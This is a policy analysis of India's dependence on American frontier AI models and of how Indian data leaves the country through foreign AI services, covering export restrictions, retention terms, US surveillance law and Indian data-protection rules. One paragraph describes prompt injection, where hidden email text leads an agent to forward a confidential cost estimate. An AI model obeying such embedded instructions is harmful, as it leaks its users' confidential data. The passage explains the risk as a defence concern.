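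This is a weak commitment. The only public source for it is Krishnan's account, in which he mentions no signed agreement, notice period or remedy if the United States breaks its word. The meaning of "trusted partners" is also uncertain. A US executive order of June 2026 uses the same phrase for those whom AI developers and federal officials choose to receive new models early (S&P Global, 2026). If Krishnan's hosts meant it in that sense, the United States could admit or refuse Indian banks and agencies one at a time, without promising anything to India as a country.

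In his letter of 26 June, written the day after Krishnan spoke, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a congressional committee that letters like the one to Anthropic do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. The Commerce Department could therefore send another without the agreement of the diplomats who deal with India. Kessler added that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

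A written agreement would be an improvement, because the United States would lose some credibility by breaking it. But governments usually keep an exception for national security in such agreements, and national security was the reason Washington gave in June.

### Losing access and losing data

Losing access to a model and losing data through it are dangers that need different remedies. An organisation loses access when someone stops it using the model, and loses data when someone else obtains the information it sent to the model.

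In May the Indian government had pressed Anthropic to host Claude inside India, according to Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears*. Officials argued that banks, telecom companies and critical infrastructure could not rely on AI hosted abroad. Local hosting would have kept more Indian data in the country, but it would not have prevented the loss of Fable 5 on 12 June. The order covered transfers within a country as well as exports, and American rules treat an Indian bank as a "foreign person" even when the server is in Mumbai.

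Local hosting might even have made the order easier to defend in court, because sending a copy of the weights to India is much more clearly an export than answering an Indian user's question from a server in the United States. The new data centres the government wants would be just as exposed to a similar order if they ran proprietary American models.

The two risks can also move in opposite directions. During the eighteen-day outage, Indian users sent no data to Fable 5, so they faced no risk of losing data through it. That risk returned when the service was restored. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and it has promised to report malicious activity to the US government.

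CERT-In faced the same problem once it had Mythos. The agency had asked for access for months, but ministry sources said it would use the model slowly because "the cure should not be worse than the problem". It began with limited datasets in an isolated environment, which limits how much sensitive information it exposes.

### A fallback or a national frontier model

The order divided Indian business leaders. IANS's *US AI export restrictions show technology is ultimate weapon* (2026) reports that Sridhar Vembu, co-founder of the software company Zoho, said it showed the growing importance of technological self-reliance. Others called for India to build its own frontier models. Outlook Business' *US Blocks Foreign Access to Advanced AI Models* reports that N. Chandrasekaran, who chairs the Tata group, shared Nilekani's preference for applications. Both sides have commercial interests. Zoho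 sells Indian alternatives to foreign software, and TCS, a Tata company, builds products that run on Claude.

A fallback model was enough for most purposes during the June 2026 restriction. An Indian company that had moved its work to Fable 5 could go back to Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed online throughout. When Fable 5's safeguards block a request, the request now goes to Opus 4.8 instead. Preparing software to switch models takes some engineering time but costs very little compared with training a frontier model.

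The second supplier has to be one that the same order could not stop. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in the same month Washington asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. An Indian bank that used Anthropic's newest model and kept OpenAI's newest in reserve could have been unable to use either. At least one of its fallbacks should be a model that the US government cannot restrict, such as an open-weight model on Indian servers.

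A lost model is harder to replace in cyber defence. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, so CERT-In could not have bought an equivalent elsewhere. But an Indian model would have solved this problem only if it had matched Mythos. A weaker one would have been just another substitute in the war room. The long wait for Mythos is therefore a good argument for negotiating access, but an argument for a national model only if India can reach the frontier and stay there.

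Relying on fallbacks also makes less sense the longer a restriction lasts. A model that is a few months old will do most jobs well enough for eighteen days. After three years it would be far behind the models that competitors and attackers were using. To keep improving it, India would need its own engineers and computing power to train and adapt models, which is a more modest aim than leading the world. How much India should spend on this ability depends on how likely a long restriction is, and a single order that lasted less than three weeks is too little evidence to judge that.

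## How data can leave India through a foreign model

Data-transfer risk is the risk that using a foreign AI service will put Indian data within reach of a foreign company or government. This can happen in five main ways. The provider may store the data abroad, or use it to train later models. A court or government may order the provider to hand it over. A thief or a software fault may expose it. And anyone who can read enough of an organisation's questions may be able to work out its plans, even if no single question contains a secret.

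Companies' own terms confirm that they store user data abroad and use it for training. Legal orders and leaks have also affected chatbot users, though no known case involves an Indian official's work. Profiling officials from their queries is so far only a fear.

### A draft tender in a chatbot

Suppose an engineer in a state public works department is preparing a tender for a bridge. The draft contains the department's confidential cost estimate, which would be valuable to bidders. She pastes the draft into ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, through her personal account and asks it to make the English clearer.

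The user's browser encrypts the text and sends it to OpenAI's servers. Encryption stops anyone along the way from reading it, but the servers must decrypt it before the model can process it. They add the earlier messages in the conversation to the text, and chips in a data centre, probably outside India, compute the reply.

The model learns nothing from this, because its weights don't change while it answers. But the software around the model saves the conversation so that the engineer can return to it. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the chat stays in her account until she deletes it. OpenAI then erases it within 30 days, unless it has to keep the text for legal or security reasons or has already de-identified it and cut its link to her account. Removing the engineer's name would do little to disguise a tender that still named the river and the district.

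OpenAI also runs automated checks for misuse. Under its published terms for developers, it normally keeps logs of prompts, replies and check results for up to 30 days. Its staff may read flagged material in some cases. The checks are unlikely to flag a bridge tender, but they might flag a question about explosives for clearing the riverbed.

OpenAI may then use the conversation to train a later model. The setting that allows this is on by default for personal accounts. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* explains how to turn it off, but says only that new conversations will stay out of training. If the engineer turns it off after pasting the tender, OpenAI may still train on that conversation.

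She could have used a temporary chat instead, but the estimate would still have left the department. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says the company does not train on temporary chats, though it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

### An agent with access to the mailbox

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as search or email. Suppose the engineer connects one to her work mailbox and shared files and asks it to check the bridge tender for gaps and draft a note to the finance department.

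The model searches the mailbox through the software around it, which runs each search request the model generates and sends back the results as text. The model processes them and generates another request. Before writing a two-paragraph note, it might process thirty emails, last year's tender and a list of contractors under investigation. The engineer typed only one sentence, but all of that text goes to the servers where the model runs.

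When staff paste text into a chatbot, they choose what to disclose, but an agent can disclose anything that the connected account can open. The department therefore has to limit which folders and mailboxes the agent can reach, as well as warn staff to watch what they type.

Data from agents can also be harder to remove. When a user disconnects an app from ChatGPT, the chatbot can no longer access the app, but material it has already drawn into a conversation stays until the user deletes that conversation, according to OpenAI's guide to deleting chats. OpenAI offers developers an option called Zero Data Retention, which keeps customers' text out of its misuse logs, but the company has to approve each customer. The option covers ordinary chat requests but not OpenAI's service for agents, which stores the state of a task until the customer deletes it.

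Other companies may receive parts of the task too. If the agent calls an outside tool, such as a translation service, the tool's owner applies its own retention rules. The engineer would then need to know the terms of every service the agent used, and she probably wouldn't know which services it had used.

### Storage and training under OpenAI's terms

In late 2026, OpenAI's terms differed a great deal between personal and business accounts. ChatGPT Enterprise is for large organisations, and ChatGPT Edu is for universities. Developers use the API to build OpenAI's models into their own software.

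| | Personal ChatGPT account | ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu | API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does OpenAI train on the customer's text? | Yes, unless the user opts out | Not by default | No, unless the customer opts in |
| How long does it keep the text? | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | As the organisation's retention policy sets | Up to 30 days in misuse logs; some services store data until the customer deletes it |
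| Can the customer choose storage in India? | No | Yes, for eligible new customers | Yes, with OpenAI's approval |
| Can the customer choose to have the model run in India? | No | No | No |

The personal column matters most for the government, because an official who has no approved tool may use a personal phone. Personal accounts are also very cheap in India. Vision IAS's news summary *Red flags in Govt* noted in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, an AI search company, were giving away subscriptions through Indian telecom companies. An organisation that pays for business accounts gets stronger terms than its staff get when they sign up on their own.

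If a model is trained on users' chats, it is unlikely to repeat intact a tender that one engineer pasted once. Critics of training worry that the model will repeat one user's document to another, and Bordoloi raises this possibility, but the passages that researchers have made language models reproduce word for word mostly occurred many times in the training data. The copy in the engineer's chat history is the greater danger because it is complete and has her name on it.

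In early 2025 OpenAI was telling an Indian court that it had no servers in the country, according to *India’s finance ministry asks employees to avoid AI tools like ChatGPT, DeepSeek* (2025), a Reuters report published by Dawn. Its business customers can now keep their saved conversations and files in India.

But a company can save text in one country and run the model that reads it in another. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* distinguishes "data residency", which determines where the saved copy is stored, from "inference residency", which determines where the chips that run the model are. OpenAI sells Indian customers only data residency. If an Indian bank pays for it, the saved copy has to stay in India, but every question the bank asks still goes abroad to be answered.

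OpenAI offers inference residency in the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. India is much larger than the Emirates and could presumably negotiate something similar. But ChatGPT customers in the Emirates are limited to GPT-5.2, an older model, so Indian officials would have to decide whether local processing was worth using a weaker model.

Even with inference residency, OpenAI may extract the text from an uploaded PDF on ordinary processors outside India, and it may handle logins and routing there too. The residency promise doesn't cover usage statistics and other records about an account. A contract that says only that "data resides in India" could therefore allow the text of a tender to leave the country every time somebody asks a question about it.

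Other suppliers set their own conditions, as Anthropic does for its Fable models. A ministry would have to compare the conditions for each service and check them again when they change.

### Court orders and government demands

A court order can override a company's promise to delete data. In 2025 a US judge hearing a copyright lawsuit by The New York Times told OpenAI to preserve chats that it would normally have erased. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had confirmed keeping users' deleted and temporary chats since mid-May, which some users had only just discovered. Most of these users were of no interest to the court, but their chats were stored on the same servers as possible evidence.

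OpenAI said the order did not change its training policies, and the order did not make anyone's conversations public. The duty to preserve new chats ended that September. Still, the order shows that a court can make a company keep data beyond the "30 days" in its retention policy, and a customer in India would have had little say in that.

Indian officials are more concerned about government demands for data. The main American law here is the CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act) of 2018, which requires communications and cloud companies under US jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they keep it. Congress passed it to settle a dispute in which Microsoft argued that a US warrant did not cover emails it stored in Ireland.

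An American warrant could therefore reach the text of the bridge tender even if it were stored in Mumbai, as long as OpenAI could retrieve it. Under the Act, investigators still need a legal order, and to read the content of messages they generally need a judge to find probable cause of a crime, so the risk to a works department that is only building a bridge is small.

Intelligence gathering is a more plausible worry for a defence or trade ministry. Congress passed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008 so that US agencies could compel American communications companies to help them monitor foreigners abroad, without a separate warrant for each person. This surveillance is secret, so the lack of a known case involving an Indian official's chatbot is weak evidence that none has occurred. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 similarly requires Chinese organisations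 to help with state intelligence work.

The US government has the same fear about Chinese AI that Indian officials have about American AI. On 19 October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove products of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Business Standard's *US bans Chinese AI DeepSeek from civilian government agency IT systems* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the department's warning that using them "may result in the transfer of sensitive data to the PRC" (China). The department also thought that China could gain "actionable intelligence" on Americans. Its wording describes a possible risk and includes no case in which this happened.

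Zero Data Retention protects against legal orders better than local storage does, at least for past conversations, because a company cannot hand over text it never kept. However, OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw the option for particular models and customers, with written notice, when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep and read the text that its checks flag.

### Breaches and leaks

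Copies can also be stolen or exposed by accident. In March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek had left a database containing users' chat histories open to anyone on the internet. Neither incident is known to have involved Indian government documents.

A government server can also leak. A large AI company probably has better security staff than a state works department, but it is a much more attractive target because it holds text from thousands of organisations. Moving the tender to the department's own server would remove it from that collection but leave it protected only by the department's own security.

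Agents can also leak data through an attack known as prompt injection. An attacker can send the engineer an email with hidden text telling the agent to forward the cost estimate to an outside address. The agent reads the email as part of its task. Because a language model receives instructions and documents as one stream of text, it may follow the attacker's instruction as if it came from the engineer. The attack can work just as well when the model runs in Delhi, so running an agent in India gives little protection if it can still send email to any address.

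### What a series of questions gives away

Even if the engineer's department forbids staff to upload confidential documents, their questions could reveal its plans. Suppose over two weeks its employees ask a chatbot about soil conditions on one bank of a river, the law on buying land in a particular district, and the interest rates on development loans. None of these questions is secret, but together they suggest where the state plans to build, and a speculator who saw them could buy the land first.

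Drishti IAS, a coaching firm for civil-service candidates, says that query profiling of senior officials could reveal national priorities, the timing of policies and weak points in government systems. Exposing weak points is a problem for CERT-In because, to use Mythos, it has to give it code that may contain flaws, and a list of those flaws would be valuable to any attacker.

To profile an organisation this way, someone has to obtain the questions, connect them to the organisation, and analyse them. The AI company already has the questions, at least until it deletes them, and often knows the user's email address. Analysis used to be the expensive step, but a language model can now summarise thousands of conversations cheaply. There is therefore no technical obstacle, but there is also no evidence that any company or government has done this to Indian officials.

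In Bordoloi's example of the official who asks about hypersonic missiles, a foreign state "gets a dump" of the prompts, which would require a legal order, a breach or the company's cooperation. Query profiling is therefore mostly a reason to take those channels more seriously, because even harmless-looking logs are worth protecting. The AI company itself, however, could profile users without anyone's help. The Vision IAS summary lists this among the government's concerns, including the possibility that companies could draw strategic conclusions from anonymised data.

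Search engines have collected officials' questions for over twenty years, but chatbots are a greater concern, mainly because people give them more detail. People type a few words into a search engine, but they tell a chatbot what they are trying to do, describe the constraints and then correct its first attempt. Anyone who reads a log of these conversations can therefore learn much more about the users' intentions.

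Bordoloi suggests splitting questions among several models so that no single company sees the pattern. This would limit what any one company could learn, but it would also give more companies some of the information, put copies on more servers that could leak them, and rely on busy officials remembering to divide up their questions. Sending everyone's queries through a shared government account might hide officials' identities better, since the company would not know which official had asked. Officials would still have to keep names and other revealing details out of their questions.

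### What the government has told its officials

In November 2024, members of the Rajya Sabha asked whether officials were using foreign tools such as WhatsApp and ChatGPT for sensitive work, and who had allowed it. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's reply, *Use of Applications and AI Tools for Official Purposes* (2024), cited the government's own email and file systems and an office manual on handling confidential papers. It did not say whether officials used ChatGPT or mention any order allowing or forbidding its use.

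Two months later, on 29 January 2025, the finance ministry's Department of Expenditure went further and sent all the ministry's departments a note saying that staff should strictly avoid AI tools on office devices, according to Outlook Business' *FinMin Directs Officers Not to Use ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Other AI Models*. The department cited the confidentiality of government data and documents. Three ministry officials confirmed to Reuters that the note was genuine.

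The note referred to "AI tools and AI apps" in general and named ChatGPT and DeepSeek as examples. Read literally, it covers Indian tools as well, so it was not quite the ban on foreign AI that later accounts often describe. It applied to one ministry and dealt with office computers and devices, so an official could still photograph a page and upload it from a personal phone.

The rest of the government did not follow. On 27 March 2025 the personnel minister, Jitendra Singh, told the Rajya Sabha that there was no specific prohibition on AI tools in any government department, according to ThePrint's *No specific prohibition on use of AI-based tools by govt depts*. This seems to contradict the finance ministry's note, unless he meant that no rule covered the whole government. He also said that his ministry kept no data on officials' use of AI, so it is difficult to know how much government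 information they have already entered into foreign chatbots.

By November 2025 the government was debating how to protect official systems from foreign AI services, including from query profiling. The public knows of this review from a report in The Indian Express and summaries of it, and the government has not published any findings. Vikaspedia, a government-run information portal, advises officials to prefer government-backed tools and to turn off chat history and training in the settings. Turning off training is sensible, but it does not stop chats from being stored, kept in misuse logs or disclosed under legal orders.

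In July 2026 a media report claimed that MeitY had told ministries not to deploy OpenAI's and Anthropic's cybersecurity models. The Press Information Bureau's fact-checking unit called the claim fake and said that MeitY had issued no direction against using either company, according to Webindia123's *PIB Fact Check debunks report of MeitY advisory against OpenAI, Anthropic use* (2026). MeitY was trying to get Mythos for CERT-In at the time, so a general ban would have been awkward.

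Four months later, officials were considering something close to one for critical departments. The same November article in Business Standard reported that the defence sector was already developing "air-gapped" language models, which run on machines with no connection to outside networks. An air gap prevents the ordinary transfer of prompts to a foreign company regardless of what staff type, while the finance ministry's note works only if every employee obeys it.

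Meanwhile, officials are using more AI. Deccan Herald reported that a parliamentary committee in 2026 described AI dashboards and AI-assisted drafting of recruitment rules in the personnel department. Departments that adopt such tools need to know which ones they may use for confidential work, which a general instruction to be careful doesn't specify.

### Whether proprietary models are the source of the risk

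The risk of data leaving India depends mainly on where a model runs and who holds the logs. The warning reported in October 2026 attributed the risk to proprietary foreign models, but open-weight and proprietary models can both run in India or abroad, with the logs held by an Indian or a foreign organization.

DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, but an Indian official who uses one through DeepSeek's website still sends everything they type to a Chinese company. If MeitY ran the same weights on isolated servers in Delhi, DeepSeek would receive none of that data. The database that Wiz found open held chats from people using DeepSeek's own service, and publishing the weights did not protect them.

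A proprietary model can run in isolation too. In 2025 Google began selling a version of its Gemini models for customers' own data centres, including ones cut off from the internet. Google still controls the weights, but it cannot see the prompts if the system is properly isolated. The bridge tender would be safer there than on DeepSeek's website. The department would still depend on Google for updates and a licence, which could affect its access to the model but would not expose its data.

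The same distinction matters for the American order against DeepSeek, which also covers other companies' services that use DeepSeek's models. A US company could host the weights in the United States and send nothing to China, and the warning about data transfer would then not apply. The Department of Homeland Security gave a separate reason that might still apply, which is that the models themselves could contain malware or other security weaknesses.

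The Indian warning is still partly true, because few owners of proprietary models let ordinary customers run them in isolation. A department can run an open-weight model in isolation, but it loses this advantage if it rents the model through a foreign website.

Buying from an Indian company does not guarantee that data stays in India either. An Indian startup can put its own brand on a chatbot and pass each question to an American model through an API. A department told to avoid foreign AI companies might buy that chatbot in good faith and still send the bridge tender abroad through the startup's server. To protect data, the policy that officials described in November would have to cover the suppliers behind an application as well as the company selling it.

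## What Indian law says about sending data abroad

Indian law lets most organisations send most data abroad. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 will let the government forbid transfers to particular countries from May 2027, but the Act covers only information about identifiable people. Stricter rules apply to payment records, insurance, stock markets and the government's own cloud systems, but almost none of them would stop an engineer from pasting a bridge tender into ChatGPT.

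### The 2023 Act and the 2025 rules

*The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (Ministry of Law and Justice, 2023) defines personal data as data about a person who can be identified from it or in connection with it. A doctor's note that includes the patient's phone number is personal data. A note without a name may be too, if the patient's village, age and rare disease identify her. Source code, cost estimates and rainfall figures are not personal data.

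Most duties under the Act fall on the "data fiduciary", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A company that handles the data on the fiduciary's behalf is a "data processor". If a bank hires an AI company to answer customers' questions, the bank is the fiduciary and is responsible for what the AI company does with the data, whatever their contract says.

The law Parliament passed lets an organisation send personal data to any country unless the government has restricted transfers there. Earlier drafts were stricter. One from 2018 would have required companies to keep a copy of all personal data in India, and one from 2022 would have allowed transfers only to countries on an approved list.

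MeitY's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) add two powers. Under rule 15, the government can set conditions on making personal data available to a foreign state or to anyone that state controls. This addresses the fear that American or Chinese law will force a company to hand over Indians' data. But an Indian order cannot cancel an American warrant, so an American AI company facing both would have to decide which country's law to break. An Indian bank could be sure of complying only if it had never sent the company readable data.

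Rule 13 applies to "significant data fiduciaries", large data handlers that the government designates based on factors such as how much data they hold, how sensitive it is and whether it affects national security. The government can require them to keep specified personal data in India, along with records of where that data has been sent. A committee that includes MeitY officials recommends which data to specify. A legal duty to keep certain data, or a copy of it, inside the country is called data localisation. This power is stronger than the country list because it would block transfers to the United States, Singapore and China alike.

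There is no public record that the government had restricted any country or type of data under these powers by 6 December 2026. It did issue an order under the Act that year, but the order concerned consent and audits, according to India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026). A restriction could not have taken effect by then, because the law comes into force in stages.

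| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | Definitions, the government's power to make rules, and the provisions that set up a Data Protection Board |
| 13 November 2026 | Registration of "consent managers", companies through which people can give and withdraw consent |
| 13 May 2027 | Duties on consent, security and erasure; individuals' rights; the Board's rulings on complaints, and penalties; the rules on transfers abroad; the power to keep specified data in India |

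*The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock* (Sharma) reports that the last date still stood in September 2026, but the Board may not be ready for it. MeitY invited applications for a chairperson and four members in May 2026. It had not finalised the appointments by 14 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). Would-be consent managers had gained the right to apply to the Board on 13 November (Verma, *DPDP Dilemma*, 2026).

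Until May 2027, companies must follow the 2011 rules under the Information Technology Act, which protect "sensitive" data such as medical records, bank details and passwords. A company may send such data abroad only if the recipient protects it equally well and the person has either agreed to the transfer or has a contract that makes it necessary. These rules are stricter on transfers than the new law, which doesn't require equal protection abroad. But the new law has much larger penalties, up to ₹250 crore (2.5 billion rupees) for poor security, and it covers government departments, which the 2011 rules don't.

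### Rules for banks, markets and government systems

The 2023 Act leaves stricter laws on transfers in place. The best-known example dates from April 2018, when the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, directed payment companies to store their payment data only in India. The RBI later explained that a company may process a payment abroad if it brings the data back to India and deletes the foreign copy within one business day or 24 hours, whichever comes first.

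The RBI has enforced this. In 2021 it barred Mastercard, American Express and Diners Club from taking on new Indian customers until they complied. It lifted Mastercard's ban almost a year later.

The insurance regulator also requires insurers to keep policy and claims records in Indian data centres. The securities regulator expects stockbrokers and exchanges that use cloud services to process data in India as well as store it there. This difference matters for AI because OpenAI sells its Indian business customers storage in India but runs its models elsewhere. That arrangement might satisfy the storage rule for insurers but could not satisfy the processing rule for stockbrokers.

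MeitY approves cloud providers for government systems and requires them to keep government data in India. The requirement applies to services that departments buy through official channels, so it doesn't cover an official who opens a free chatbot account on a phone. Procurement rules can also exclude suppliers. In 2020 the finance ministry required bidders from countries that share a land border with India to register before they could win public contracts, a measure aimed mainly at China. It didn't restrict where data could be sent, and it didn't affect American companies.

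### A bank, a ministry and a medical startup

Suppose a bank uses an American model to answer customers' questions in chat. A customer asks why her payment to a pharmacy failed, and the bank's software attaches the payment record so that the model can explain.

From May 2027 the bank will need a lawful basis for using her data in this way, a valid contract with the AI company and reasonable security. If the data leaks, the bank must tell her and the Board, and give the Board a detailed account within 72 hours. She can also ask the bank for the names of the companies that received her data. The transfer is lawful as long as the United States stays off the restricted list. If the AI company also trained its models on the chats, it would be using the data for its own purposes, and the bank would need a separate lawful basis to allow this.

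The RBI's direction is harder to comply with. The attached record is payment data, so the foreign copy should be deleted within a day, but OpenAI normally keeps misuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. The bank could remove the record before sending the question, or ask for Zero Data Retention, which keeps customers' text out of those logs.

That option may clash with another of MeitY's new rules. From May 2027 a fiduciary must keep personal data and processing logs for at least a year, and MeitY gives the example of a company that has to make sure its cloud provider keeps them too. The bank could argue that its own copy in India is enough. If the Board disagreed, Indian privacy law would require the AI company to hold the logs that a foreign court or a thief might obtain. Banks have other preparations to make, and *Finance world resets for data privacy rules, faces DPDP compliance test*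 (Mohan, 2026) calls this one of the sector's toughest compliance tests.

Suppose an official in the commerce ministry asks an American chatbot to shorten a paper on how far India will cut tariffs in talks with Washington. The paper names no individuals, so the 2023 Act doesn't apply. The Act therefore doesn't require the ministry to have a contract with the AI company, or anyone to report a leak to the Board. Rule 15 would not apply even if the US government obtained the paper, because it also covers only personal data.

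Older laws might apply. The Official Secrets Act of 1923 makes it a crime to pass secret official information to someone with no right to it. The Public Records Act of 1993 forbids taking central government records out of India without approval, with a penalty of up to five years in prison, but it exempts records sent abroad for an official purpose. An official tidying a paper for the minister could plausibly claim that exemption. Punishing the official under either law would not give India control of the copy on the American server.

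In the third case, a startup rents GPUs in Singapore to adapt an open-weight model to read Indian medical records. Patients gave their records to a hospital for treatment. Training a commercial model is a different purpose, so from May 2027 the startup and the hospital will normally need the patients' specific consent. With that consent, the records can go to Singapore, which is not on any restricted list.

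The startup might be able to avoid needing patients' consent in two ways. It could remove whatever identifies the patients, since the Act doesn't apply to data about people who can't be identified. That is difficult with detailed records, because a date of admission and a rare diagnosis may be enough to identify someone. Or it could rely on the Act's exemption for research, which covers processing that will not lead to a decision about a particular person. The Act doesn't define research, so it is unclear whether building a commercial product counts. If it does, the rest of the Act wouldn't apply, including any future ban on transfers to Singapore. The startup would still have to follow MeitY's standards for research, which include using only necessary data and keeping it secure.

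The government could instead order significant data fiduciaries to keep health records in India. The order would bind a large hospital chain if the government had designated it as one, but not a small clinic or an undesignated startup that collected the same kind of record.

### Secrets that are not about people

The tariff paper shows that the 2023 Act does little about the risks officials say they fear. Parliament wrote the Act to protect individuals from misuse of their data. Officials worry about defence research, weak points in government software, and plans that someone could infer from a series of questions. Almost none of this is personal data. For example, the Act might protect the name of the official who asked about hypersonic missiles, but not the defence ministry's interest in them.

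The Act sets only loose limits on the state, even when the data it holds is personal. Government bodies need not erase personal data on request, and the central government can exempt whole agencies for reasons such as security or public order. These provisions give the state freedom to use citizens' data, but they also remove a legal reason for exempt agencies to be careful about which AI company receives it.

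In 2020 a government committee under Kris Gopalakrishnan, a co-founder of Infosys, proposed rules for "non-personal data", mainly to make companies share it. The government never turned them into law. A general law against exporting non-personal data would be hard to write, because it would have to distinguish a tariff paper from the millions of ordinary spreadsheets that companies email abroad every day. The government can protect its own documents more simply, by telling departments which AI systems they may use and writing conditions into the contracts. The promised consultation paper on AI could cover this, though it was not among the themes Vaishnaw gave for the paper.

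### Training a model without handing over the data

A proposed national system, the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) for AI training, might solve the medical startup's problem. It would let developers train models on data from hospitals, banks and public agencies without receiving the data. On 31 October 2026 MeitY announced a handbook on the system, prepared with the iSPIRT Foundation, a volunteer-run technology think-tank. The handbook is a draft for discussion, and nobody has to use it. *India's DEPA Framework* (Abrar, 2026) reports that pilots are planned in finance and healthcare.

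Removing names would not be enough, according to the handbook, which Business Standard's *India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy* (2026) quotes: "Simple anonymization won't work due to re-identification risks and utility loss." The alternative, which iSPIRT's *DEPA is India's structural response to AI's prevailing political economy* describes in more detail, works roughly like this for the startup and two hospitals:

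1. The hospitals describe their records on a data exchange, and the startup finds them there.
2. All three sign an electronic contract that software can read. It sets out which records the startup may use, for what purpose and with what privacy limits.
3. The hospitals encrypt their records and send them to a "confidential clean room", a sealed area of a computer that even the machine's owner cannot look into.
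4. The chip proves cryptographically that it is running the approved software. Only then does the clean room receive the keys to decrypt the records.
5. The model trains inside. The trained model and a log of what happened come out, and the records do not.

Webindia123's *MeitY launches DEPA handbook to enable secure data sharing for AI training* (2026) reports that Ajay Kumar Sood, the government's principal scientific adviser, summed this up as "the model travels to the data, rather than the data travelling to the model". This simplifies slightly, because in iSPIRT's own example three drug companies upload encrypted trial data to a shared clean room. The companies keep control over how the data is used, but that control depends on processors that can provide a sealed area for it. These processors come mainly from American companies such as Intel, AMD and Nvidia, so India would have to trust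 their designs.

A trained model can itself reveal something about the records. The handbook's answer is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect the result. Let D and D′ be two sets of records that are identical except that one patient is missing from D′. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for every set S of models it might produce,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

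δ is a tiny allowance for failure, and ε sets the strength of the guarantee. If ε is 0.1, adding the patient makes any result at most about 1.1 times as likely, so someone who studies the model learns almost nothing about whether she was in the data. The factor rises to 2.7 if ε is 1, and to nearly 3,000 if ε is 8, where the formal guarantee is weak. A claim that a model is "differentially private" therefore means little without the value of ε.

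To do this, the software limits how much any one patient's record can change the model's weights at each training step, then adds random noise. More noise gives more privacy but makes the model less accurate, and accuracy tends to fall most for small groups, such as patients with a rare disease.

The guarantee, like the 2023 Act, is also limited to protecting individuals. A model trained on a hospital's records could still reveal that the hospital has an unusually high death rate, since that pattern doesn't depend on any one patient. A ministry that trained a model on its files could not rely on differential privacy to hide a policy that appears in hundreds of them.

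Critics of the handbook have asked whether it gives patients enough say. iSPIRT replies that relying on consent alone can ruin the data. When a Canadian stroke registry asked every patient for permission in 2004, few took part, and those who did were healthier. About 7% of them died in hospital, compared with 22% of the patients who had not consented. A model trained on that registry would have learned little about the worst strokes. This is a good reason not to rely on consent alone, but iSPIRT accepts that it doesn't remove the legal duty to get consent where the Act requires it.

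DEPA for training would not help the official with the tariff paper, who wants to use a model, not train one. iSPIRT has a related system for using models, called private inferencing. In its first deployment, a bank and a financial technology company ran more than two million checks in two weeks to see whether they had customers in common, without showing each other their lists. Looking up a customer takes far less computing than running a large language model. To protect the tariff paper in the same way, an American AI company would have to put its model inside a clean room that the company could not see into.

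### Whether India should keep more data at home

The simplest response to data-transfer risk would be to make organisations keep more data in India, which is known as localisation. Opponents say this costs too much, because a foreign supplier has to duplicate its systems in India, and a small one may leave instead. In 2014 the European Centre for International Political Economy, a think-tank that favours free trade, estimated that localisation across every sector would cut India's economic output by 0.8%. That figure is old and came from an economic model, so it is a rough guide at best.

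When AI has to process data locally, the loss of quality may matter more than the cost. Storing files in India is cheap, but processing them there with AI requires expensive chips and a copy of the model's weights. An Indian hospital that had to process data locally might be limited to an older model, as OpenAI's customers in the Emirates are, and its patients could receive worse care.

India also earns a lot from processing other countries' data. Its outsourcing companies handle foreign firms' payrolls, insurance claims and customer records, and the 2023 Act exempts them from most of its duties when they process foreigners' data under foreign contracts. If India passed a strict localisation law and Europe and the United States copied it, TCS and Infosys would be among the companies to lose business.

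A new localisation mandate would also make India's trade talks with the United States harder. US trade officials have complained about the RBI's payment-data rule for years. In a joint statement in February 2026, the two countries promised to address burdensome barriers to digital trade and to work towards digital trade rules in a fuller agreement, though the statement doesn't forbid localisation. India has otherwise avoided binding promises. It stayed out of the World Trade Organization's e-commerce negotiations, and its 2025 trade agreement with the United Kingdom commits it only to consult Britain if it offers another country guarantees on data flows. India would therefore give up unusual freedom if it promised the United States free movement of data.

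Supporters of localisation point to the RBI's success. Foreign card companies objected to the payment rule, then built the required systems and stayed. Digital payments kept growing quickly, although most of the growth came from UPI, an Indian system that the rule hardly affected. The RBI also got the unrestricted access to payment records it wanted for its supervisors, who can inspect a server in Mumbai without asking another government for help.

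That is a good argument for localisation as a tool of supervision, but a weaker one for localisation as a defence against foreign governments, because an American company may still have to hand over data it stores in Mumbai. iSPIRT, which wants India to control its data, agrees that storage in India is not enough. It concludes that the government need not reject foreign AI providers or insist on domestic hardware for every system, as long as it can set the rules and check that suppliers follow them.

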